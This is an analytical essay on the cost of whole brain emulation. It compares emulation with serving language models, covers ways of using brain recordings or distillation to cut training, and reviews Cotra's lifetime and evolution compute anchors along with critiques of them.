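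An emulation that ran faster than a human would do more work in each hour. The memo's author thinks that 20,000 chips could run one at up to five times human speed, which would bring the cost of an hour's work down to $8,000. The appendix gives reasons to doubt that speed. Each arriving signal moves about 64 bytes, and these scattered reads and writes reach only 10 to 30 percent of a chip's normal memory speed. At one signal per synapse per second, 20,000 chips could run the emulation at roughly one to three times human speed, even with over 40 percent of the synapses gone.

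### Human-scale simulations so far

Researchers have already run models with as many neurons as a human brain, which gives a partial check on these estimates. None was an emulation, since nobody has a wiring diagram of a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe them as feasibility studies, meant mainly to find out whether a computer could handle a network of that size.

The largest simulation is the Digital Twin Brain, which Lu and colleagues published in 2024. It has 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. The researchers set the connections from brain scans at three-millimetre resolution, then adjusted the model until its activity resembled the activity in scans of a volunteer doing a visual task. It ran on 14,012 GPUs, 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired.

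One hour of that brain's activity would take between 0.9 and 1.7 million GPU-hours. The memo's central estimate is 20,000 GPU-hours, even though it assumes a brain with more complicated neurons and over three times as many synapses. Some of the difference comes from the hardware, because Lu and colleagues used older chips with 16 gigabytes of memory each, while an H100 has 80. The rest would have to come from better software, and no human-scale run has yet shown such a gain.

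The same simulation suggests that the memo may overstate how much memory is needed. The simulation's GPUs had 224 terabytes in total, so each synapse took up less than 5 bytes, compared with about 20 in the memo's version before weak synapses are removed. At 5 bytes per synapse, 170 trillion synapses would fit on about 11,000 H100s. But such simple synapses may not do everything real ones do, and 5 bytes would leave little room for the values that learning requires.

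An earlier run shows that real simulations can occupy many times more hardware than a count of the necessary operations would suggest. Yamazaki and colleagues (2021) simulated a human-scale cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement, on Japan's K computer. Their model had 68 billion neurons but only 5.4 trillion synapses, and it ran 578 times slower than real time. The K computer's peak speed was 1.13 × 10^16 FLOP/s, so each simulated second occupied enough capacity for 6.5 × 10^18 operations, or 1.2 million per synapse, compared with the estimate of 80,000 from the data tables.

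### What a frontier model costs to serve

The price customers pay is one measure of a language model's running cost. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives $10 to $30 per million output tokens for leading models in 2026. A 2,000-word document takes about 3,000 tokens, which cost 3 to 9 cents. A person would need several hours to write it, and so would an emulation running at human speed. At $40,000 an hour, the emulation's document would cost over a million times as much.

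Long reasoning narrows the gap only slightly. The 1.6 million tokens in the GPQA-diamond example would cost $16 to $48, while the price of one hour of emulation would buy between 1.3 and 4 billion tokens. These token prices include the developer's profit but not the charge for input text, which can be a large part of the bill when a model processes long files.

The other way is to count chips. The memo assumes that one copy of a frontier model runs on 8 to 16 H100s, which cost $16 to $32 an hour at the same rental rate. Epoch AI's "few dozen" GPUs would cost roughly $50 to $100 an hour. If the models of 2028 to 2030 need a hundred chips per copy, as the memo suggests they might, an hour will cost $200, about what the memo allows for a senior human worker. On these figures, an hour of emulation costs between 200 and 2,500 times as much as an hour of a language model.

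The two methods give such different ratios because the first counts the model's speed in writing in minutes what takes a person hours. That is fair only if the model's document is as good as the person's. Counting chips ignores both speed and quality, so the smaller ratio is safer to use. Even so, a factor of 200 is far more than the factor of about two that free training could offset for a developer that splits its spending evenly between training and running. OpenAI's projected spending on research computing in 2025, $9 billion, would pay for 225,000 hours of emulation at $40,000 an hour, enough for about 110 emulations to work 2,000 hours each.

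### Ways to make an emulation cheaper

The simplest reply is that the more detailed model may include unnecessary detail. An integrate-and-fire neuron takes about a hundredth of the computation of a five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, and neurons account for almost all of the arithmetic in an event-driven simulation. But simpler neurons wouldn't reduce the number of chips, which depends on the memory needed for synapses. Even 1 petabyte, the bottom of Zanichelli and colleagues' range, would fill 12,500 H100s and cost $25,000 an hour. Simpler neurons would let the simulation run faster on those chips, until memory speed became the limit.

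Removing synapses would directly reduce the memory an emulation needs. Biological synapses vary widely in strength, and most are weak. The memo's appendix suggests that builders might delete the weakest 50 to 90 percent. Deleting 90 percent would cut the memory from 3.5 petabytes to 0.35 and lower the cost to about $9,000 an hour.

Results from artificial networks are partly encouraging. Villalobos and Atkinson found that at the largest scale in their data, developers could remove about 90 percent of a vision network's weights without losing performance. In each round, the developer deletes the smallest 20 percent of the remaining weights, resets the others to their starting values and trains the network again. Reaching 10 percent of the original size this way takes about 4.5 times as much training as the original run. An emulation's builders can't reset a brain to birth and have it live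 the same life again with fewer synapses. They would have to delete synapses from the finished copy without knowing which memories the weak ones help to store.

Neuromorphic chips could avoid much of the data movement by keeping each group of neurons next to the memory for its synapses. They also do work only when signals arrive. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 had a million neurons and 256 million synapses, and Hala Point, a system Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take about 75 Hala Point systems to match the number of neurons in a human brain and more than 1,300 to match the synapses. The chips suit simple neurons best, since Hodgkin–Huxley models are hard to run in an event-driven way. A company that wanted to sell emulations by the hour would have a strong reason to pay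 for better designs. Cheaper general-purpose chips would help less, because they would also make language models cheaper to run.

The most radical reply is to give up copying the brain's dynamics. Carlsmith's estimate for matching the brain's functions, 10^15 FLOP/s, is 14,000 times lower than the figure for the more detailed emulation. If arithmetic were the only limit, about 15 H100s could supply that much compute for $30 an hour, roughly what a frontier model costs to serve. But one way to reach the lower figure is to train a smaller network to imitate the emulation, which would bring back the cost of training.

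## The case for using brain data to shorten training

Developers could combine copying with machine learning by training a smaller network to imitate an emulation, using recordings of living brains to guide the training of an ordinary network, or starting from a rough scan and using training to fill in what the scan missed. Supporters of the last two approaches think brain data can shorten training long before anyone has enough of it to copy a brain.

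### Recordings as an extra training signal

Gwern (2018), in *WBE and DRL*, described an approach called brain imitation learning and credited it to a Reddit commenter, starspawn0. A developer trains a network on a task in the usual way but also trains it to match measurements of people doing the same task. The measurements could come from electrodes on the scalp (EEG), scans of blood flow in the brain (fMRI) or a camera that tracks the eyes. For example, a driver looks at the parts of a scene that matter, so a network that learns to predict the driver's gaze does not have to discover those parts on its own.

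The aim is to imitate an average brain rather than a particular one. A developer might show the same images to many people, record their brain activity, and train a network to match each person's recordings in turn. If the network learns what their brains have in common, it might learn new tasks from fewer examples, as people do.

The argument for using brain recordings is that ordinary training data leave out a lot of information. Someone who labels a photograph "cat" does not tell the network which other animals the cat resembles, or which part of the picture they based the label on. Brain activity may contain some of that information. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, treats a person's observable actions as a projection of their brain activity, so even an imperfect recording might include information that doesn't appear in their words or actions. Donoso, who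 works at a neurotechnology company, accepts that it would be pointless to use expensive scans to reconstruct text that developers already have. He would use recordings only for a few valuable steps in training, such as teaching a model human preferences or step-by-step reasoning.

### What the experiments have found

A recent experiment tested the idea on movement. Kapitonova and Ball (2026), in *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control*, trained two types of network to move a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles towards a target. For brain data, they used recordings from the motor cortex of three macaques that had made similar reaches. Each network learned to minimise

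reaching error − α × similarity to the cortex

The similarity score measures how closely the network's activity patterns correlate with those in the monkey's cortex during the same reaches, and α sets how much the score counts in training. The finished network runs without brain data.

Compared with training on the task alone, using the recordings cut the median squared error on the training targets by 12.9 to 72.5 percent, depending on the monkey and the type of network. On directions that neither the recordings nor the training had covered, the reduction was 13.4 to 66.0 percent.

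Some of this gain may have little to do with brains. Training a network to match almost any structured signal can stop it from relying on quirks in its training examples, an effect called regularisation. To test for this, Kapitonova and Ball paired each reach with the recording of a different reach. With the second monkey's data, the mismatched recordings cut one type of network's error by 17 percent, while the correctly matched ones cut it by 56 percent. In that case, at least, most of the gain depended on pairing each reach with its own recording.

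The advantage over copying behaviour was much smaller. Networks that learned to match the cortex had the lowest error in 10 of 18 comparisons, and networks that learned to match the monkeys' hand movements had the lowest in the other 8. Tracking a hand is far easier than recording from inside a brain. Both researchers have posts at a company called NeuroMentum AI. They measured accuracy rather than computation saved, and they tried 40 values of α to find the best one. A developer who had to repeat that search could easily use more computation than the recordings saved.

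Kapitonova and Ball also review studies from 2025 and 2026 that report that brain recordings helped with understanding speech, processing several languages and deductive reasoning. In *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026) describe the gains in this field as modest and warn that some may come from regularisation.

### How many examples a recording can replace

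Lewis and colleagues work out an exchange rate between brain data and ordinary training data, using a simple linear model. The task depends on an input with many features, such as the pixels of an image, and the brain responds to only some of them. The learner first uses n_B brain recordings to find out which features those are. It then trains on n_T labelled examples, with a penalty for relying on features that the brain ignores. If ε is the error on new examples, the exchange rate ρ is the number that satisfies

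ε(n_B, n_T) = ε(0, n_T + ρ × n_B)

When ρ is 3, for example, each recording replaces three labelled examples. Recordings help because they show which features the brain ignores as irrelevant, leaving the learner fewer features to learn about.

But if the task depends even slightly on features that the recordings miss, even an unlimited supply of recordings can replace only a fixed number of labelled examples. If that number is one million, a developer with a million labelled examples gets a result that would otherwise take two million, saving half, while a developer with 99 million saves only 1 percent. Language models train on trillions of tokens, so on this reasoning brain data would help them little with language in general. It would be most useful for skills with few examples to learn from.

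Recordings also have to be cheap enough relative to labels. In a simulation of fMRI with settings that favour brain data, Lewis and colleagues find that recordings are not worth collecting once each costs 20 times as much as a label. The simulation is linear, unlike real brains and networks, so the exact threshold means little. But Gwern had already suspected in 2018 that a simpler method with much more ordinary data would usually do better.

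### A model of the mouse's visual cortex

The best-developed attempt to learn a brain's responses from recordings is a model of mouse visual cortex that Wang, Fahey and colleagues describe in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Nature, 2025). They showed natural videos to awake mice and recorded the activity of neurons in the visual cortex. The main part of the model, called the foundation core, learned from more than 900 minutes of recordings, covering about 66,000 neurons in eight mice.

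The model is an artificial neural network with four parts. The first uses the position of the mouse's eye to work out what the mouse sees, and the second uses running and pupil size to represent how alert the mouse is. The third, called the core, turns the outputs of the first two into a set of visual features. The fourth predicts each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of the features at one place in the mouse's field of view.

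Wang and colleagues scored the predictions by their correlation with the recorded activity, on a scale where 1 is the best that the noise in the recordings allows. On data from an earlier study, the model scored 25 to 46 percent higher than the previous best. The team then froze the core and fitted only the other parts to new mice. The resulting models needed less than 30 minutes of recordings to score above 0.65 in every mouse, compared with more than 60 minutes for models trained from scratch. The models also predicted responses to moving dots and other artificial patterns, although their training had included only natural videos.

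A model that scores 0.65 accounts for roughly two-fifths of the variation that a perfect model could predict. The saving in recording time may matter more to emulation than the score. Much of what Wang and colleagues learned about one mouse's visual cortex also held for other mice, so a project could learn that part once and then fit each new brain with much less data.

The model leaves out most of what an emulation would copy. Its predicted neurons have no synapses between them and all draw on the same core, whose structure is an engineering choice. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, it is a simulation of the cortex rather than an emulation. Its 66,000 neurons are all excitatory and amount to less than a tenth of a percent of the roughly 70 million in a mouse's brain. The recordings were made at six or seven images a second, which is too slow to show the timing of individual signals,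 and they come from mice with their heads held still in front of a screen. The model also has no rule for lasting change at synapses.

Even so, the model's parameters reflect some of the brain's structure. The team fitted the model to recordings from a mouse whose visual cortex other researchers later mapped with an electron microscope. A simple classifier used each neuron's weights to predict which of 11 cell types it belonged to, and was right 32 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent by chance. Recordings might therefore help to fill gaps in an incomplete scan.

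### A rough scan that training completes

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asks what AI projects could have built by 2020 with a trillion times more computing power. One of his answers, "Neuromorph", starts with a scan too coarse to reconstruct anyone's brain. The builders make a simulated brain that fits the scan as closely as possible and fill in the missing details at random, within biologically plausible limits. They run it for a simulated year to see whether it learns anything. Kokotajlo expects the first attempt would probably produce gibberish, so the builders would adjust the starting conditions and the rules by which neurons change, then try again.

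He estimates that running an emulation takes 10^17 FLOP/s, based on a 2008 figure for Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, and rounds a simulated year up to 10^25 FLOP. The search he imagines has 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains, or 10^10 one-year runs, and takes 10^35 FLOP. That is a trillion times his figure for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The more recent estimate of 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s for a detailed emulation, which also counts synapses, would raise a simulated year to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. At that rate, 10^35 FLOP would be enough for about 230 million runs.

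Neuromorph avoids some of the hardest parts of emulation. Researchers don't have to recover the strength of every synapse, and the search does most of the functionalization. They also don't have to check the result against the original person, because Kokotajlo accepts that the person's memories and personality may be lost.

But the builders still have to preserve and scan a brain, though in less detail, and provide a simulated body and surroundings. They also pay the full cost of running a brain-sized simulation, both during the search and afterwards. At $40,000 an hour, one simulated year costs about $350 million, so even 100 runs would cost $35 billion. Each generation also has to finish its year before the next can start, so the whole search lasts 100,000 simulated years. Kokotajlo's imaginary computers are fast enough for that, but at three times human speed the search would take more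 than 30,000 years.

The scheme makes economic sense only if the scan provides a good enough start that a handful of training runs will do. Nobody has tested this on a mammal's brain, although researchers have trained models of parts of the fly's brain with the wiring fixed by a connectome. The AI researcher Rohin Shah doubts that the search would succeed, because a rough scan leaves so much undecided. The builders would have to decide how the senses feed into the network, which hormones to include, and whether to start with a baby's brain or an adult's. Every open question multiplies the number of versions to try. *What more compute does for brain-like models* replies to Shah, but it does not endorse using such models to reach human-level AI either, partly because they might be harder to interpret.

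### Distilling a finished emulation

In distillation, a common machine learning technique, a developer trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the behavior of a larger one, the teacher. A finished emulation could be the teacher. The student might keep many of the brain's abilities without the neuron-by-neuron simulation that makes an emulation expensive to run.

If this worked, it could pay for itself quickly. Suppose the developer runs the emulation for 100,000 hours to generate training data, at $40,000 an hour, for a total of $4 billion. Suppose the student then costs $30 an hour to run, about the price of hardware that reaches Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s. Using the student instead of the emulation would save almost $40,000 per hour of work. Ignoring the cost of training the student, the data would pay for themselves after about 100,000 hours of work, which a thousand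 copies working 2,000 hours a year would finish in under three weeks. But the 100,000 hours of training data is only an illustration, and nobody knows how much the student would need.

The amount depends partly on whether the student learns from the emulation's behaviour or from its internal activity. A person talking produces a few words a second. In that second, at the firing rates Carlsmith finds most plausible, the person's neurons fire between 9 billion and 86 billion times. Much of that activity is redundant, so the student would not learn billions of times faster. But many internal processes can produce the same sentence, and a student trained only on the sentence may learn one that gives the wrong answer to the next question.

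Internal activity also lets the developer train the student in parts. Each part can stand in for one region of the brain, taking the signals that reach the region and learning to produce the signals that leave it. All the parts can train at once, and the developer can see which one is going wrong.

An emulation would be a much better source of data than a living brain. In Lewis and colleagues' model, recordings lose value because they are noisy and miss features that matter to the task. The computer running an emulation holds every variable in the emulation and can replay the same moment as often as the developer likes. Kapitonova and Ball's experiment is still a reason for caution, because data from the cortex helped training only slightly more than data from the hand. But they used averaged recordings from one area of the brain, so a complete record might help more.

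Responses lasting a few seconds should be the easiest to distil. The emulation's synapses hardly change in that time, and the developer can save its state and ask it thousands of questions from the same starting point. A thousand ten-second answers would take less than three hours of running time and cost about $110,000.

Behavior over months is much harder to capture, because it depends on what the person learns, forgets and comes to believe in that time. Producing a single example of how the emulation behaves over a year requires simulating the whole year, which costs about $350 million and takes four months at three times human speed. Errors also accumulate, since the student starts each day in the state in which it ended the last. And a frozen emulation couldn't teach long-term learning at all.

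### Imitating a brain without copying a person

One objection is that these systems imitate people without preserving anyone. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons (2025) calls language models successful simulations of the brain, and a network that also learned from EEG would still be a simulation. A distilled student model might resemble the original person more closely, but Schons says it is unclear how accurate a model must be to preserve someone's identity.

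Brain recordings can capture something about an individual. *State of Mind* (2026) describes a model that forecasts people's fMRI activity, using up to 46.6 hours of recordings from each person watching *Friends*. Using all of the data instead of half improved the forecasts by only 0.8 percentage points. Each point in an fMRI scan averages over a great many neurons, so more hours of scanning would not reveal the individual synapses that store a person's memories.

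Cheap cognitive work, however, doesn't require preserving the individual. A client who needs a contract doesn't need the software to remember a particular lawyer's childhood. Gwern goes further and calls emulation "in some ways, the worst and least efficient way" to reach human-level AI. He expects that a network trained to imitate brains could reach that level long before anyone copies a brain.

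However, a network that imitates an average brain does not acquire any particular lawyer's knowledge, so it has to learn the law from documents, as a language model does. Its developers would have to show that adding brain data costs less than getting the same result with additional ordinary training. With distillation, the cost of the brain data includes building the emulation.

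## How much computation learning took, and how much of it machines must repeat

An emulation can save only the training that a machine would otherwise need. Nobody has built a machine that matches a person, so the amount of training this takes is unknown, and forecasters have tried to estimate it from biology. The lowest of the usual estimates, the lifetime anchor, and the highest, the evolution anchor, differ by a factor of 10^17 before any adjustment.

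Both figures come from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020). Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wanted to forecast when developers could afford to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To do this, she estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods. She released the report as a draft and called its numbers "very much in flux" in the accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines*.

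### One lifetime

Cotra assumes that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow from an infant into a fully productive adult. Using Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, she gets

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Even in 2020, 10^24 FLOP was not much computation for training a machine. DeepMind had used about 10^23 FLOP, at a cost of roughly $1 million, to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra doubts that a machine could learn with as little computation as a child, so she multiplies the 10^24 FLOP by 1,000, which gives 10^27 FLOP.

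Her main reason is that neural networks need far more experience than people do. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 3,000 years to read, or roughly a hundred of the 32-year lifetimes she assumes. AlphaStar needed 10,000 lifetimes of playing StarCraft, and OpenAI Five needed 200 of playing Dota 2. Larger networks also tend to need more data, so a machine that uses ten times as much computation per second as a brain could take about a hundred times as much computation to train.

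Cotra also cites a brief investigation by one of her advisers, Paul Christiano, which found that human-made devices typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts, but cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. She thinks training a machine is more like manufacturing a device than running one. Babies may also be born with useful expectations, for example about faces or the edges of objects, which developers would have to build into a machine or let it learn. She calls the resulting factor of 1,000 somewhat arbitrary.

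The last step raises the median about tenfold, to 10^28 FLOP. Cotra reasons that if 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model, because several could afford to. She therefore rules out anything below 10^23 FLOP and lowers the probability of values between 10^23 and 10^27, the lowest ones most. This removes about 30 percent of the probability in her lifetime estimate.

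Her median is thus 10,000 times the brain's own computation, and most of that factor comes from evidence about machines and markets. The report's figure of 10^27 FLOP already includes the factor of 1,000, although Epoch AI's summary presents it as the result of plugging in the brain's speed.

The lifetime figure also depends on what counts as the brain's computation. At the 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s estimated for a detailed emulation, 32 years would take 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, and the emulation would use 10^24 FLOP in its first 20 hours. If machines could learn with as little computation as the unadjusted anchor implies, copying a brain would save less computation than the copy would use in a day.

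### Every nervous system since the first neurons

The evolution anchor covers the whole process that produced the human brain, including all the animals that left no descendants. Cotra puts the first neurons about 600 million years ago and rounds the time since then to 10^16 seconds. She assumes that about 10^21 animals were alive at any moment, each computing about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm:

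10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

Biologists estimate that between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive today. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, so Cotra assumes 10,000 FLOP/s per nematode, or about 10^25 FLOP/s for all of them. Seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform nearly as much, 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, but humans have existed for only a tiny part of the period and were rare for most of that time. Small animals were probably about as numerous throughout the period as they are now, so Cotra bases her average on them.

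She leaves the median at 10^41, although she sees ways to do better than evolution, and says she spent less time on this anchor than on any other. Her figure is a hundredth of the 10^43 in Yudkowsky's dialogue, a modest difference for estimates this rough. People also cite 10^45 as the computation of evolution, but that figure comes from a separate calculation by Ege Erdil based on energy.

Cotra gives the lifetime anchor a weight of 5 percent and the evolution anchor 10 percent. Three estimates between them are based on a brain-sized neural network, with medians of about 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 10^38 FLOP and weights of 20, 30 and 15 percent. The medians rise with the time it takes for the network to get feedback on its performance. She gives 10 percent to an estimate based on the size of the human genome and the last 10 percent to the possibility that even evolution's total computation would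 not be enough.

### Which process corresponds to training

Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, thinks that training a machine should be compared to learning within one lifetime. Both start with a learning procedure and use experience to adjust the connections in a network. In his view, evolution corresponds to programmers writing the learning procedure, and the genome to their source code. Programmers can reason about what to write, so they don't need to repeat evolution's trial and error.

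Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, contrasts this with the view that evolution worked rather like a learning algorithm trained on millions of lifetimes and filled the brain with finely tuned machinery. On that view, programmers would have to redo all that design work. Byrnes mostly rejects it. He accepts that the layout of the brain's networks and the settings of its learning rules need some tuning, but thinks a small team could find good values by trial and error.

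The size of the genome somewhat supports his view. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. Byrnes estimates that an adult brain contains at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes, about 17 times the size of the whole genome. If that estimate is even roughly right, experience may well supply most of what an adult knows.

But a small amount of information can take a lot of computation to find, just as a short password can take a long time to guess. Cotra's genome-based estimate assumes a model with only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, yet its median is 3 × 10^33 FLOP because each trial would have to last for years. She also doubts that researchers could design such a compact model without first learning how the genome builds a brain.

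Evolution may have reduced the computation a child needs for learning in several ways. A newborn's brain already has much of its large-scale wiring. Its learning rules determine which synapses change, by how much and at what age. Its drives affect what it learns from, because a baby that likes faces and voices will spend its time on the things that teach it language. A developer who gives a machine only the same amount of computation as a childhood, without these advantages, should expect a much worse result.

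Cotra thinks machines may have to make up for the missing advantages during training. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, applies the same simple rule to every piece of data, whereas a person can reason about what a new fact implies. She doubts engineers will write a rule by hand that learns as efficiently as people do. She expects developers to rely instead on meta-learning, in which ordinary training produces a network with its own, better way of learning new skills.

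Meta-learning could take a lot of computation for the same reason that evolution did. To find out which of two networks is better at learning a profession, a developer may have to watch both of them learn for months or years of simulated time. Her 10^38 estimate is based on this reasoning and assumes that developers must repeat part of evolution's task, but with a more efficient method than natural selection.

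Byrnes disputes some of Cotra's reasons for adjusting the lifetime anchor upwards. He assumes that the brain uses a learning algorithm that people could understand but have not yet discovered. If so, the large amount of data that today's networks need is only weak evidence about the brain's algorithm, and companies' failure to build transformative AI is no evidence for raising the anchor, because they could not have used a method that nobody knew. He also objects that estimates of the brain's FLOP/s already allow for the inefficiency of doing a brain's work on computer chips, so a further penalty for human engineering counts the same inefficiency twice.

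Byrnes thinks that such an algorithm might eventually need less computation than a brain does during childhood. For example, one line of code that calculates a sine wave might replace a circuit of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm. All this assumes that someone finds the algorithm, and Byrnes does not claim to be sure that anyone will.

Byrnes estimates that the ratio of training computation to running computation is about seven orders of magnitude lower in brains than in language models scaled up to the size of a brain. A rough calculation gives a similar gap. Under the Chinchilla law, a model should train on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so a model with 10^15 parameters, one for each synapse on the high estimate, would train on 2 × 10^16 tokens. Reading them at four tokens a second would take a person five million lifetimes. Training also takes about three times as much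 computation per token as running, which brings the difference to a factor of about 15 million.

Byrnes says he has no great explanation for the gap. Present networks may learn inefficiently, in which case a better algorithm would close it. Or evolution may have prepared the brain so well that a single lifetime of learning was enough. Both could be true, since evolution might have found a better algorithm.

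### Why 10^41 may be too high

Taken literally, the evolution anchor leads to predictions that have already failed. The world's nervous systems perform 10^25 FLOP/s, so in a hundredth of a second they do as much computation as it took to train AlphaStar. Cotra points out that, by this anchor, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which probably resembled tiny jellyfish. Neural networks also learned to recognise objects and control movement with far less computation than evolution used, although natural selection strongly favoured both abilities.

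Natural selection searches inefficiently because each life provides so little information. It acts through the number of offspring an animal has, which depends heavily on luck. Gradient descent calculates whether raising or lowering each weight in a network would reduce the error, so a network with a billion weights gets a billion separate corrections from one batch of examples.

Food and space, rather than the needs of a search, also determined how many animals, such as worms, lived at once, and a developer could probably manage with many fewer. The developer could also test directly for intelligence instead of waiting to see which animals survived droughts and parasites. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reports that one critic, Marius Hobbhahn, thinks evolution is so inefficient that he would cut the evolution anchor's weight to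 3 percent.

Ahuja and Schmidt try to use energy to set an upper limit on evolution's computation. They start from Erdil's calculation, which converts energy that the Earth received from the Sun into FLOP at the lowest energy per operation that physics allows. Living things are much less efficient than this physical limit. Using the efficiency of the human brain instead lowers the result from 10^45 to 6 × 10^40 FLOP, and using that of the whole body lowers it to 2 × 10^40, a fifth of Cotra's figure.

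This is weaker evidence than the close agreement with Cotra suggests. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. At the physical limit that Carlsmith used for his ceiling, 600 million years of that sunlight could power about 10^54 FLOP, a billion times Erdil's total. The published figures must therefore count only a small part of this energy, and a different choice of what to count could change them by many orders of magnitude.

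### Why 10^41 may be too low

Cotra counts only the computation inside nervous systems. Rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating some of the animals' environment, including weather, food, predators and rivals. Jennifer Lin, one of the critics Ahuja and Schmidt review, adds that the simulated animals would need bodies with senses and muscles, and that the program would need to be able to produce as wide a range of brains as biology can.

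Estimates of the extra computation differ by more than 30 orders of magnitude. Nuño Sempere's range is 5 × 10^27 to at least 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is negligible next to 10^41. Another critic estimates 10^60 for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to improve on these figures but gave up because nobody knows how simple a world could be and still produce intelligence.

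The computation needed to simulate the animals' world depends heavily on how detailed that world must be. Suppose it may use 4 × 10^24 FLOP per simulated second, less than half of what the animals' nervous systems use. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each ten-metre by ten-metre square would get almost 10^12 FLOP/s. That is less than a modern gaming graphics card provides, but it would be enough for a reasonable imitation of the physics. Divided among 10^21 worms, however, the same computation gives each one only 4,000 FLOP/s. If every worm needed surroundings that took 10^11 FLOP/s to simulate, the total would rise to 10^48 FLOP.

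The anchor might also be too low because evolution was lucky to produce humans. *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines the argument that engineers should be able to produce intelligence because blind evolution did. But anyone considering this argument must live on a planet where evolution succeeded, even if it failed on almost all others. If only one in a million Earth-like planets ever produces intelligent life, rerunning evolution from the start would take about a million attempts and an expected 10^47 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil also estimates this effect at up to six orders of magnitude.

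Shulman and Bostrom find some evidence that intelligence did not evolve by luck alone. Octopuses can solve unfamiliar problems, but the last ancestor they share with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system. Crows also became clever independently of apes. The selection effect cannot explain these cases, because humans would be here to study evolution whether or not octopuses were clever. The cases suggest that the path from a simple nervous system to flexible problem-solving is not extremely improbable.

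That leaves the origin of neurons, which came earlier, and the last stage, from ape-like to human intelligence, which happened only once. If 100,000 of our ancestors were alive at any one time over the past six million years, each computing at the rate of a modern human brain, they performed about 2 × 10^34 FLOP. Even if the last stage took so much luck that a search had to repeat it a million times, the repetitions would take 2 × 10^40 FLOP, less than the anchor already includes, provided the search could restart from apes each time.

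How far to correct for luck also depends on a dispute in probability theory. Under the self-indication assumption, people should treat their own existence as evidence that many observers exist, which supports the view that intelligence evolves easily. Under the rival self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist. Their existence is then much weaker evidence about how often evolution produces intelligence, so the worry about luck remains.

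Cotra thinks it about 90 percent likely that evolution's total computation, or less, would have been enough to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. The evolution anchor can be far off and still serve as a rough upper limit. It is much less useful for estimating how much computation emulation would save, because no developer plans to use anywhere near 10^41 FLOP.

### What developers use now

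Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest published estimate for a single model. Newer models may have used more, but companies rarely disclose how much computation their training took.

Grok 4's training took about 500 times as much computation as the unadjusted lifetime figure, but only a twentieth of Cotra's adjusted median and one 200-trillionth of the evolution anchor. The world's nervous systems perform as much computation in 50 seconds as Grok 4's training took.

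Developers pay for more than the final training run. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024 went into experiments and unreleased models, rather than the final training runs of released models. Developers use these experiments to find better network designs, data and training methods. In Byrnes's comparison, this search is the programmers' version of evolution, so a fair estimate of how much of evolution's work machines must repeat would include it.

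Even a generous allowance for experiments makes little difference to the comparison with evolution. If a developer used ten times as much computation on experiments as on a final run the size of Grok 4's, the total would be 5.5 × 10^27 FLOP, still less than a ten-trillionth of evolution's. Experiments matter more in the comparison with a lifetime, because they would bring the total to more than half of Cotra's adjusted median.

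### What machines inherit from human writing

Language models also avoid some of the computation that learning would otherwise take, because they train on what people have already worked out. A model trained on a physics textbook does not have to repeat the experiments behind it. Evolution and a lifetime of learning had shaped the writers' brains, and many of the writers had built on the work of earlier generations.

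The human learning behind that text took at most about 10^35 FLOP. This is the total if each of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived had performed a full lifetime's computation, and it is about 200 million times as much as Grok 4's training took. The actual figure is lower, because many people died young and most of their computation contributed nothing to any text. But a machine that had to discover the contents of a library for itself might have to repeat a good deal of the computation that did contribute.

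People continue to help a model learn after it has trained on existing text. In Cotra's example, a developer automating a telephone help desk might first train a model on text from the internet, then on transcripts of human staff dealing with customers, and finally on people's ratings of its answers. A small network can learn to predict these ratings and then judge many more answers than people could.

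Such judgements could let developers avoid the training that takes the most computation. A parent can praise a child for brushing her teeth tonight, so she does not have to learn from a toothache years later. Similarly, an experienced scientist can tell a model at once that an experiment looks badly designed, so the model gets in seconds a lesson that may have taken the scientist years to learn. If enough long-term skills can be taught this way, developers will not need the years-long trials behind Cotra's 10^38 estimate.

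Machines can sometimes learn a skill without learning from people. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. But its designers could give it the exact rules, a simulation of the board that took little computation, and a clear signal of who had won. Law and medicine have nothing comparable, so the human record helps much more in those fields.

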